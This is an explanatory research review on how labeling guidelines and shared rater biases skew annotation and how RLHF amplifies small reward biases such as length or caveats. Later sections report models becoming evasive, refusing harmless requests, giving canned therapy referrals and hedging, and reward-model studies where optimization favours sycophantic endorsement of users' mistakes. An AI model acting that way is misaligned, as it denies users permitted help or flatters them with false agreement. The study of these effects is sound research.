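Low agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. In this experiment, raters disagreed widely about individual articles, but their average rating still shifted when the definition changed. Giving more weight to confident raters would not make the labels much more reliable, because those raters gave more extreme ratings without agreeing more closely with one another.

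### Guidelines that divide raters

Raters' politics mattered in an experiment on recognizing arguments, though they made little difference to the ratings of news articles. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) adapted four guidelines from earlier projects. Under the loosest, raters were supposed to mark any opinionated claim, and under the strictest, only sentences with evidence for or against the topic.

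The researchers recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups of similar size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one guideline at random and labeled up to ten sentences about cloning or the minimum wage. Each of the 600 sentences received 16 labels, one for every combination of guideline and group.

The strictest guideline led raters to mark the fewest sentences as arguments. The main study's rates appear only in graphs, but in the pilot, raters marked 50% of the sentences under the strictest guideline and 64% under one that accepted reasoning as well as evidence. These figures are uncertain because the pilot did not balance the groups, and in one case a single person labeled all 600 sentences.

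How much labeling rates varied between groups also depended on the guideline. Under the loosest one, the rates at which people marked sentences as arguments did not differ significantly by politics, gender or age. Under the other three, they differed by politics and gender, and under the two that required backing for a claim, they also differed by age. Conservative men marked more sentences as arguments than the other groups.

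Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that complexity alone doesn't explain these patterns. Even with the loosest guideline, agreement between groups was low because they marked about the same number of sentences but often different ones.

The same guideline can move different groups' labels by different amounts, which makes it harder to separate a label into a guideline effect and a rater effect. If a project hires mostly from one group, as with the suicide hotline, that group's reading of the guideline becomes part of the shared bias.

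The choice of guideline also changes how well a model scores. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained BERT on about 17,000 sentences from an existing dataset and tested it on the sentences they had relabeled. Its F1 score on those sentences was about 70 out of 100 against labels from the guideline based on that dataset, and about 59 against labels from the strictest guideline.

### Labels that move when the definitions stay the same

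Labels can still differ when raters are given the same definitions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters in the US to five versions of a labeling screen. All the raters read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples. The versions differed only in how they presented the questions about these two categories and in what order. In each version, three people labeled each of 3,000 tweets.

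| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

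The share of tweets that raters labeled as hate speech varied by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the share they labeled offensive by up to 7.4. Both shares were lowest when the questions appeared together. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing both options made them focus on the difference between hateful and merely offensive language. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

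The effect of question order may be less stable. In an earlier study that Kern and colleagues describe, raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when they answered that question first and 39.3% when they answered it second. In the new experiment, the same kind of change in question order within each tweet moved the rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

Kern and colleagues then trained separate BERT classifiers on the labels from each version, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the labels agreed across versions, and how well the models' predictions did. For offensive language, alpha among the four versions with separate questions was 0.70 to 0.74 for the labels and 0.86 to 0.90 for the predictions. Training seems to have removed much of the random error in those labels.

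For offensive language, the version with both questions on one screen stood out. Its labels agreed with those from the other versions at only 0.63 to 0.66, and its model's predictions agreed with those of the other models at 0.68 to 0.75. This would be expected if training averages out errors that differ from tweet to tweet but keeps a bias that runs through the whole dataset. No version stood out in this way for hate speech.

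The models differed modestly in accuracy. Kern and colleagues tested every model on labels pooled from all five versions and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the model trained on the one-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. The layout changed how often people used each label, but the models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions.

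A larger change to the task can have a larger effect. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of labeling how one sentence relates to the next when no linking word makes the relation explicit. If one sentence reports the assassination of Caesar and the next reports a new series of civil wars, the second could describe a result of the first or simply a further event.

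In one task, workers chose a phrase to link two sentences, such as "consequently" or "in addition". In the other, they wrote a question that the second sentence answers, such as what the result of the assassination was. The researchers translated both kinds of response into the same set of labels. For each task, they collected ten responses for each of about 1,200 sentence pairs and kept every label that at least two workers had chosen.

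The two tasks produced at least one label in common for 88% of the pairs, but exactly the same set of labels for only 6%. They also differed in which labels they overused. On 602 pairs that trained annotators had also labeled, the linking-phrase task produced the label "result" 187 times when the trained annotators had not used it, compared with 110 times for the question task. For "contrast", this happened 84 times in the question task and 39 times in the linking-phrase task.

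Pyatkin and colleagues traced some of these biases to the options workers had. In political speeches, workers often chose the phrase "considering this", which the researchers counted as a sign of a result. The question task had no equivalent option. Neither task made clear whether workers had to consider the whole of both sentences, so some labeled a relation inside one sentence or between parts of the two. The researchers found that workers resolved this ambiguity differently depending on the task.

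The workers were not randomly assigned to their tasks, so this comparison is less well controlled than the others. The two groups had 199 and 43 members, and each had passed a test on its own task, so some of the difference may come from which workers passed.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models mostly on labels from the linking-phrase task. A model trained on labels from all the text types predicted the most common linking-phrase label for 47% of pairs from political speeches, but the most common question-task label for only 29%. The figures were 58% and 50% for Wikipedia articles, and 52% and 39% for novels. Changing the task hurt performance more than moving to a different kind of text.

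The researchers pooled the responses from both tasks for the 1,200 pairs and trained a model on the full distribution of labels. Its accuracy on labels by trained annotators rose from 29% to 41% on newspaper text and from 34% to 43% on TED talks, but fell from 70% to 67% on Wikipedia articles. Different tasks bias labels differently, so pooling them may cancel some error that would remain if more workers did a single task. The pooled data also had twice as many responses for those pairs, which may explain part of the gain.

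### The missing test on chatbot answers

In all four experiments, people classified or scored one item at a time. Comparing two items cancels any shift that affects both equally, so some of the 0.80-point gap between definitions of linguistic bias might disappear if raters chose the more biased of two articles.

An article with many slurs would probably keep a high rating under the labels definition, while one with loaded verbs would probably lose much of its rating, so their order could reverse. But Wessel and colleagues had only one rater for most combinations of article and definition, too few to measure how often this happened.

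A direct test would randomly assign raters to different guidelines, have them compare the same pairs of chatbot answers, and train a reward model on each group's comparisons. A search of preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside an AI company.

The nearest experiment with people used a delivery task instead of a chatbot. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), different groups compared the same 50 pairs of short segments of behavior. The researchers trained some groups to judge a segment by the total reward it earns and others by how far it falls short of the best possible behavior, and they worded the question to match. The trained groups' choices fitted the intended standard better than those of an untrained control group. Instructions can therefore change preference comparisons, at least when people receive a worked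 example, practice and feedback. But the researchers were trying to teach a precise standard, so the study doesn't measure how much an ordinary guideline unintentionally biases raters.

Other studies have varied the instructions or scoring method for model graders, though they don't replace a test on human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt for the model that labeled the data. Labels from the more detailed prompt matched human preferences 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the basic prompt, and the researchers concluded that a small gain in label quality may noticeably improve the final policy. *AIR* (2025) compared scoring methods for model graders when building preference data.

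Data from existing RLHF projects can't isolate the effect of guidelines, because something else usually changes with them. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes more than a million human comparisons, collected under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The safety guidelines also told raters to focus on adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit harmful answers. If raters favored more cautious responses in the safety data, the reason could be the guidelines or the prompts.

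The first part of the missing experiment need not be expensive. In the earlier example, raters pick the response with caveats 57% of the time under a guideline that gives credit for caveats, and 50% of the time under a neutral one. A researcher would need about 700 independent comparisons per guideline to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if each rater made many of the comparisons, because one person's choices tend to be correlated.

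Training the reward models would require far more data. A third group of raters using the same guideline as the first would also help, because two reward models trained on labels from the same guideline will still differ somewhat by chance. The effect of changing the guideline is the difference beyond that.

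## How does training enlarge a small shared tilt?

Even without that experiment, the mathematics of RLHF can show what a bias in the reward model would do to the policy. Length makes a convenient example because it is easy to count. Suppose raters who follow the same guideline lean slightly towards longer answers, and the reward model learns this lean exactly:

reward = quality + b × length

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The coefficient b is the extra reward per token, in the log-odds units of the Bradley-Terry formula.

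### From the reward to the policy

Training maximizes the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's responses, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model produce response y. When β is small, the policy can move far from the starting model with little penalty.

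At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. That requires reward(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every response, which gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a standard result, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use it to calculate how training shifts normally distributed features of a response.

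Now suppose that the lengths of the starting model's responses roughly follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance s², and that length is independent of quality. The quality term then has no effect on length, and the policy's distribution of lengths L is proportional to

exp(−(L − μ)²/(2s²)) × exp(bL/β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal curve with the same variance and a new mean:

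new mean length = μ + b × s²/β

The increase in length depends on the size of the bias, how much the starting model's responses vary in length, and how weak the penalty is.

### A worked example

Suppose b is 0.01 per token, and the starting model's responses have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. If two responses are equally good and one is 50 tokens longer, its reward is 0.5 higher, and raters pick it 62% of the time. A 50-token gap is typical, since two random responses from this model differ by about 56 tokens on average.

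| β | How often the policy produces the longer response rather than the shorter one | Mean length after training | Share of the starting model's responses that are at least that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 225 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 250 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 450 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

The second column assumes that the starting model was equally likely to produce either response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, in that case, a policy trained with β = 1 reproduces the reward model's preference probabilities. With a smaller β, the policy exaggerates them.

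The same thing happens with a feature that a response either has or lacks. In the earlier example, caveats were worth 0.3. If 20% of the starting model's responses contain caveats, and those responses are no better or worse than the rest, the share rises to 31% at β = 0.5 and to 83% at β = 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider an even smaller tilt in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, though they have no data showing that this happens. If this raised the chance of picking one response from 50% to 53%, the reward difference would be only 0.12. Training would then multiply the odds of that response by exp(0.12/β), or about 3.3 at β = 0.1.

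The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. They trained with β = 0.02, but that value is comparable with those in the table only if both reward models score on the same scale.

Repeated training can also weaken the penalty. Some developers train a policy, use it as the new starting model and train again. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds against the same reward are equivalent in theory to a single round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore bring the mean length to 450 tokens, with each round adding 50. Collecting new comparisons between rounds would not prevent this if the raters still used the same guideline.

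### Quality and other features

Training raises quality as well as length. If quality scores among the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 1, the length term, with a standard deviation of 0.5, accounts for a fifth of the reward's variance. If both terms are normal, it also accounts for a fifth of the policy's gain in reward, whatever β is. Under these assumptions, the bias grows in proportion to quality and doesn't displace it.

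In practice, training probably runs out of ways to improve an answer's quality before it runs out of ways to exploit the raters' shared bias. For example, once an answer to a factual question is correct and clear, there is little left to improve, but it can always be made longer.

The bias still adds b × s²/β to response length without the assumption that length and quality are independent. If better answers tend to be longer, training lengthens responses for that reason too. If better answers tend to be shorter, the two effects partly cancel.

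A bias towards length also increases other features that correlate with length. Suppose the starting model's responses contain two caveats on average, with a standard deviation of one, and the number of caveats has a correlation of 0.5 with length. At β = 0.5, the length bias would add about half a caveat per response, even if the guideline gave no credit for caveats. A researcher who noticed the extra caveats might search the guideline for an instruction to add them and find none.

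### Where the formula becomes unreliable

The assumptions are less plausible at 450 tokens, which is five standard deviations above the starting mean. The starting model would almost never write a response that long, but half of the trained policy's responses would be longer.

At that distance, the result depends on the shape of the curve's tail. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks like a bell curve with a slightly longer right tail. At β = 0.5, it gives a mean length of 267 tokens, not far from 250. At β = 0.1, it gives no finite answer, because each extra token multiplies a response's weight by about 1.11 while the tail shrinks by only about 8% per token. The policy would keep writing until it reached the developer's length limit.

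The reward model is also less reliable there. The raters compared responses that were mostly between 100 and 300 tokens long, so their choices don't show whether they would prefer 500 tokens to 450. They might find both tedious, but a reward model that had learned a constant bonus per token would keep adding it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the starting model can produce at all. The result then depends on rare, extreme responses. Real training may also stop well before it reaches the policy in the formula. So 450 is better read as a sign that the penalty has become too weak to contain the bias than as a forecast.

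The direction of the change is easier to predict than its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of the result that doesn't assume a normal curve. If the penalty is strong, the average of any feature changes by roughly its covariance with the reward among the starting model's responses, divided by β. For length, that covariance is b × s², which gives the formula above. A feature that never varies in the starting model's responses has zero covariance with the reward, so training cannot amplify it.

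Researchers tested the predicted direction on questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the kept answers endorsed the mistake more often on questions where endorsement scored higher, and less often on the others. The results support the prediction about direction, but the test selected among finished answers instead of training a policy, and it doesn't show where the reward models' bias came from. According to the proof, a few very high-scoring responses can also reverse the direction that the averages suggest when optimization is strong.

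### Random errors in the labels

Random errors weaken a preference. Suppose that errors reverse one label in five, regardless of what the responses look like. The reply that is 50 tokens longer then wins 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 38%, or about 57% of comparisons. In general, when a share w of the labels is right, random errors multiply any departure from 50% by 2w − 1, which is 0.6 here. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses this formula.

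The fitted score difference falls from 0.5 to about 0.3, and b falls from 0.01 to about 0.006. At β = 0.5, training would add about 30 tokens instead of 50. Small differences in quality shrink by about the same factor, so the policy also improves less. Raising β would have much the same effect.

Random flips also don't create a length preference. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses half the time, they still do so after 20% of the labels are flipped at random, because 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%. Now suppose the raters instead pick the longer response automatically in one comparison out of five. This changes only a tenth of the labels, since they would have picked the longer response in half of those comparisons anyway, but the longer response now wins 60% of the time.

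Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels fit this account. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of different sizes on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. The models became less confident, with predicted win probabilities closer to 50%, but mostly still ranked responses correctly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on entirely random labels scored 53% and 45% on two benchmarks where guessing scores 50%.

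Collecting more labels makes the estimate of b more precise. If the pairs are equally good responses drawn at random from the starting model, 1,000 comparisons estimate b to within about 0.002, and 100,000 to within about 0.0002. At β = 0.5, the predicted mean length is then 250 ± 10 tokens with the smaller dataset and 250 ± 1 with the larger one. Neither range comes close to 200, the starting mean length, which a neutral guideline would leave unchanged.

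If raters' judgments are correlated, the estimate of b gains precision more slowly as raters are added. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation widens the range of likely values for b but doesn't move its center towards zero.

Training enlarges accidental errors too. With 1,000 comparisons from neutral raters, the estimate of b would typically be about 0.001 too high or too low, and at β = 0.1 this would change the mean length by more than 20 tokens. These errors shrink as the dataset grows, and they differ from one reward model to the next, so developers can also reduce them by averaging several reward models.

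### Why several reward models make the same mistakes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much such averaging helps, using T5 language models. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text each copy sees. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, using the same labels but different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size.

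The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they predicted preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with 71.4% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when used to choose the best of 16 outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot replies.

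Averaging reduced these individual errors. The researchers averaged five reward models at a time to pick the best of several summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the winner with an ordinary output from the starting model.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Share of prompts on which it beat the starting model |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
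| Average of five with different pretraining | 90% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same labels, so it could make the same errors it was meant to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those labels. Averaging still helped, but there were also more cases in this evaluation where further training made the policy's outputs worse.

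Some errors survived the averaging because all the reward models made them. The researchers trained policies on the average of five models with different pretraining and tracked how the outputs changed:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In the human labels, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The same summaries also copied more of the original. The longest sequence of characters they shared with the post doubled, although the labels favored copying only slightly.
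- About half of the chatbot's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data.
- News summaries trained only for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The first two results resemble the worked example, in which a small lean in the labels becomes a large change in the policy. Training reward models with different seeds doesn't correct such a lean, because they all learn it from the same comparisons.

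The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy toward replies very different from the labeled data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reward models can therefore share an error that the raters did not have, so a strange habit in a trained model doesn't prove that the guideline called for it.

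The reward models for the news summaries were trained without preference comparisons, to detect whether one text supports another. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A guideline that told raters to judge accuracy alone could also encourage summaries that make fewer claims.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the random seeds but not the labeling guidelines, so their results can't separate bias that came from the guidelines from bias the raters already had. Averaging reward models trained on labels collected under different guidelines might cancel some of the bias from the guidelines, if those guidelines leaned in different directions.

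## Have labeling instructions made models evasive or prone to hedging?

Developers have partly blamed their own labeling instructions for making chatbots evasive (refusing or deflecting requests) and prone to hedging (adding caveats or expressions of uncertainty to answers). The best-documented case is about evasiveness and comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Anthropic's harmlessness data

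Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic collected two separate datasets of preference comparisons. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

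The researchers wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" or "harmless", so they mostly let workers interpret these words for themselves. The first round of data collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness.

A worker who picks the more harmful of two replies has also identified the less harmful one, so the reward model can learn from the reversed label without losing any information about that pair. The problem is which pairs the workers see.

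Suppose a worker asks for help with a bank robbery. One reply refuses and the other offers a plan, so the worker picks the plan and asks a follow-up question. The model's next two replies may well both discuss getaway cars. The worker doesn't get to compare a curt refusal with a reply that explains why the robbery is a bad idea and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues informally call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". They write that, beyond the first exchange, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might be like, because the data only showed them what to avoid.

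The question also favors refusals. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so a reply that engages with the request can at best tie with it, even if it is much more useful.

### Therapy for any sign of displeasure

Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

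They supported this by scoring a policy on the two kinds of prompts separately. On helpfulness prompts, its scores stayed within the usual range of the replies that workers had compared. On red-teaming prompts, its scores reached the top end of that range, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Refusing is also easier to learn than helping, since the model only has to recognize harmful requests.

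Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score, which is in log odds, directly as the reward and set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.001. They thought the penalty had very little effect on the policies for most of training and might be unnecessary.

Suppose that workers who compare replies only on harm favor a flat refusal over an engaged reply 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. If 10% of the starting model's replies to sensitive questions are evasive, the formula from the previous section predicts that more than 85% will be evasive after training at β = 0.1, and nearly all at β = 0.001. Real training stops long before that point, but the example shows that a penalty this weak would not keep the effect of even a modest preference small.

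One possible reason that a merely unhappy user got the same treatment as a bank robber is that the reward model was unsure which standard to apply. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both datasets may first classify a prompt as ordinary or harmful and then apply the standard for that kind. A complaint about a bad day falls somewhere in between. Suppose an evasive reply scores 1.5 points more than an engaged one if the prompt is harmful, and 1 point less if it is ordinary. A reward model that weighs the two standards by their probabilities will favor the evasive reply whenever it gives the prompt more than a 40% chance of being harmful. If the workers' labels had given evasion a bonus of only 0.5 points, the threshold would be 67%, and fewer unhappy users would get a referral.

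The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets did conflict. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half of the comparisons right, so these models had learned something systematically wrong for the other dataset, such as always preferring the reply that does what the user asks.

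This result doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the prompts also differed. Workers asked for advice and edits in one task and for insults and help with crimes in the other. Larger reward models were also better at distinguishing the two standards. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest.

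Anthropic partly solved the problem without new harmlessness labels, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them. The final model still deflected some harmless questions. When asked who the most beautiful person was, it apologized and said it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters.

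### What Anthropic blamed

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues later reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that these models often gave canned refusals and, after one objectionable request, could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Because the old labeling instruction asked only which reply was less harmful, they wrote, it "likely produced a significant amount of data favoring evasiveness". In their introduction, they state more definitely that the evasiveness was ultimately due to crowd workers rewarding it.

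"Likely" is the better description because the researchers inferred the cause without testing it. They wrote a new instruction telling workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but they used it only when workers compared finished models, where it changed the models' Elo scores (ratings computed from win rates). All the human harmlessness labels used in training were collected before this instruction. The researchers did not run the direct test described in Section 3, in which only one group's guideline includes the added sentence.

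Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe the old instruction as asking for the more harmless reply, but workers in the red-teaming task actually picked the more harmful one. In a footnote, they suggest that this reversal may also have caused the evasiveness. If workers gave evasive replies too much credit, adding a sentence to the guideline might be enough. If the reversal meant that conversations rarely contained a good reply to a harmful request, workers would instead have to steer the conversation towards better replies, as Bai, Jones and colleagues recommended.

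A third possible cause, which the first paper emphasizes, is the weight that harmlessness had in training. In the simplified calculation above, tripling this weight has the same effect on the reward as tripling the bonus that workers give to evasion, so the finished model's behavior can't show which one was responsible. The researchers could make a model avoidant or engaged by changing the balance, so the labels weren't the only cause. But this doesn't rule out the labels as a cause, since a higher weight on harmlessness would not have taught the model to be evasive if the harmlessness data had rewarded engagement.

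A separate study supports the idea that the question made workers favor refusals. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Refusals lowered the overall ratings more than any other error. So people who apply their own criteria to ordinary requests strongly dislike refusals. But the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and people may be more tolerant of a refusal when the request is dangerous.

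Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also found suggestive evidence. They replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model, which judged each pair of responses by one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, a much broader criterion than choosing the less harmful response. The resulting policy was "virtually never evasive". But they had also changed the labeler and the starting model. The starting model had been trained on revised replies that were rarely evasive, which may explain much of the improvement.

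Too much training on the new principles, in turn, made the policy scold users or add stock phrases, such as telling them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading samples and reported no measurement. This is still one of the few cases in which developers tried to correct a habit in a model's replies by changing only the written standard.

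### Caution in the helpfulness instructions

The advice to seek professional help may not have come only from the harmlessness task. In its detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic told workers that on important or sensitive questions the assistant should be "even more humble" and encourage the user to seek expert advice. Bai, Jones and colleagues reproduce an example from these instructions about introducing a new dog to a cat. The reply described as great advised the owner to go slowly, give each animal its own space, and consult a vet, breeder or trainer if serious problems arose.

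This is sensible advice, and the instructions also warned against irrelevant chatter. But a worker might take the referral itself as a mark of a good reply, as the crowd workers in Section 2 did with the examples in their guidelines. If so, workers would have favored advice to see a professional in both datasets, in one because the instructions praised it and in the other because it is harmless.

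Anthropic didn't measure how many workers read these instructions or how often they rewarded referrals. The policies became less evasive when trained on more helpfulness prompts, which suggests that the harmlessness data were the main cause of the evasiveness. A habit like this is hard to trace to one instruction, because a developer may have encouraged it in several places.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that underspecified instructions to labelers can also cause some unwanted behavior after RLHF. GPT-4 could become too cautious with safe requests, refusing them or hedging excessively, and it could also still produce harmful content in response to unsafe ones. When the instructions are underspecified, the direction of the error depends on the raters' own habits, as with the US hotline number in the self-harm example from Mu and colleagues. But OpenAI gave only a brief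 explanation without data, so it's unclear how much of GPT-4's caution came from gaps in the instructions.

### Did telling raters that lying isn't helpful make models more honest?

Caveats about safety and about facts are different kinds of hedging, and a model can overuse one while neglecting the other. Hosking and colleagues asked several models how to make sloe gin. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, warned that making it at home might be illegal in some places and advised against trying without proper knowledge and equipment. But across the study's tasks, raters judged Llama 2 more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The gin warnings may have come from the researchers' system prompt, which included instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content, so we can't tell from this example what raters rewarded during Llama 2's training.

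On factual questions, written instructions usually call for more honesty about uncertainty than raters reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. After RLHF, their larger models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the researchers write that this is presumably related to the instruction. They did not test this by training a model on labels from workers who had not received the instruction. RLHF also improved the larger models on most other tests, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with honesty.

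Other observations in the same paper suggest that the instruction had limited effect. The researchers didn't expect workers to check many facts. The detailed instructions warned that the assistant had no internet access and often made up websites, and told workers to be very suspicious of any link. Yet workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, even though they could have checked by clicking. Some of those choices may date from before the warning, since Anthropic added guidance during the project.

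The reward models did worst on the behavior the instruction addressed. On a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each pair, the better reply was an admission of not knowing, and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the misleading reply said that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 votes to win. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. The researchers had written this reply, and the reward model had learned only from text written by models, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the failure. Still, the example resembles the conflict in Section 2 between a long answer with an error and a short one that is correct.

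### Raters trust a confident tone

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how much tone affects judgments of accuracy. They had models reply to the same kinds of requests under different hidden instructions. One told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked errors in 1,500 replies, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of them. The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

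| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked factual errors in cautious replies more than half as often as the researchers did, but in authoritative replies less than a tenth as often. As a result, they ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. The researchers' figures are rough, because each is based on about 60 replies and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also point out that the cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two groups on authoritative replies is too large for the small sample to explain.

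The workers' written instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They evidently checked too few, and their guesses about the rest depended on tone. They also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on an agreement measure with a maximum of 1) than about refusals (0.94), as one would expect if factual errors take much more effort to find.

Raters also gave higher scores to more assertive replies. A third group of workers rated each reply's assertiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which caused the other, since a good answer may also sound more confident. The raters who scored overall quality had instructions to use their own judgment, so any preference for confidence came from them rather than from a written criterion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study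 of what people reward in AI responses, cites this as one of several findings that raters reward features they were never asked to judge.

The same study has some evidence that a written list of criteria can change overall scores. The workers who marked errors also gave each reply a quality score, and those scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of workers who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, which is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. One person's error marks and quality score would agree more closely than two different people's, even if the list had no influence.

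### Expressions of uncertainty lose comparisons

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar preference in data that developers use to train reward models. They counted expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's...") in four public preference datasets, including one from Anthropic.

| | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
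|---|---|---|
| Contain an expression of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

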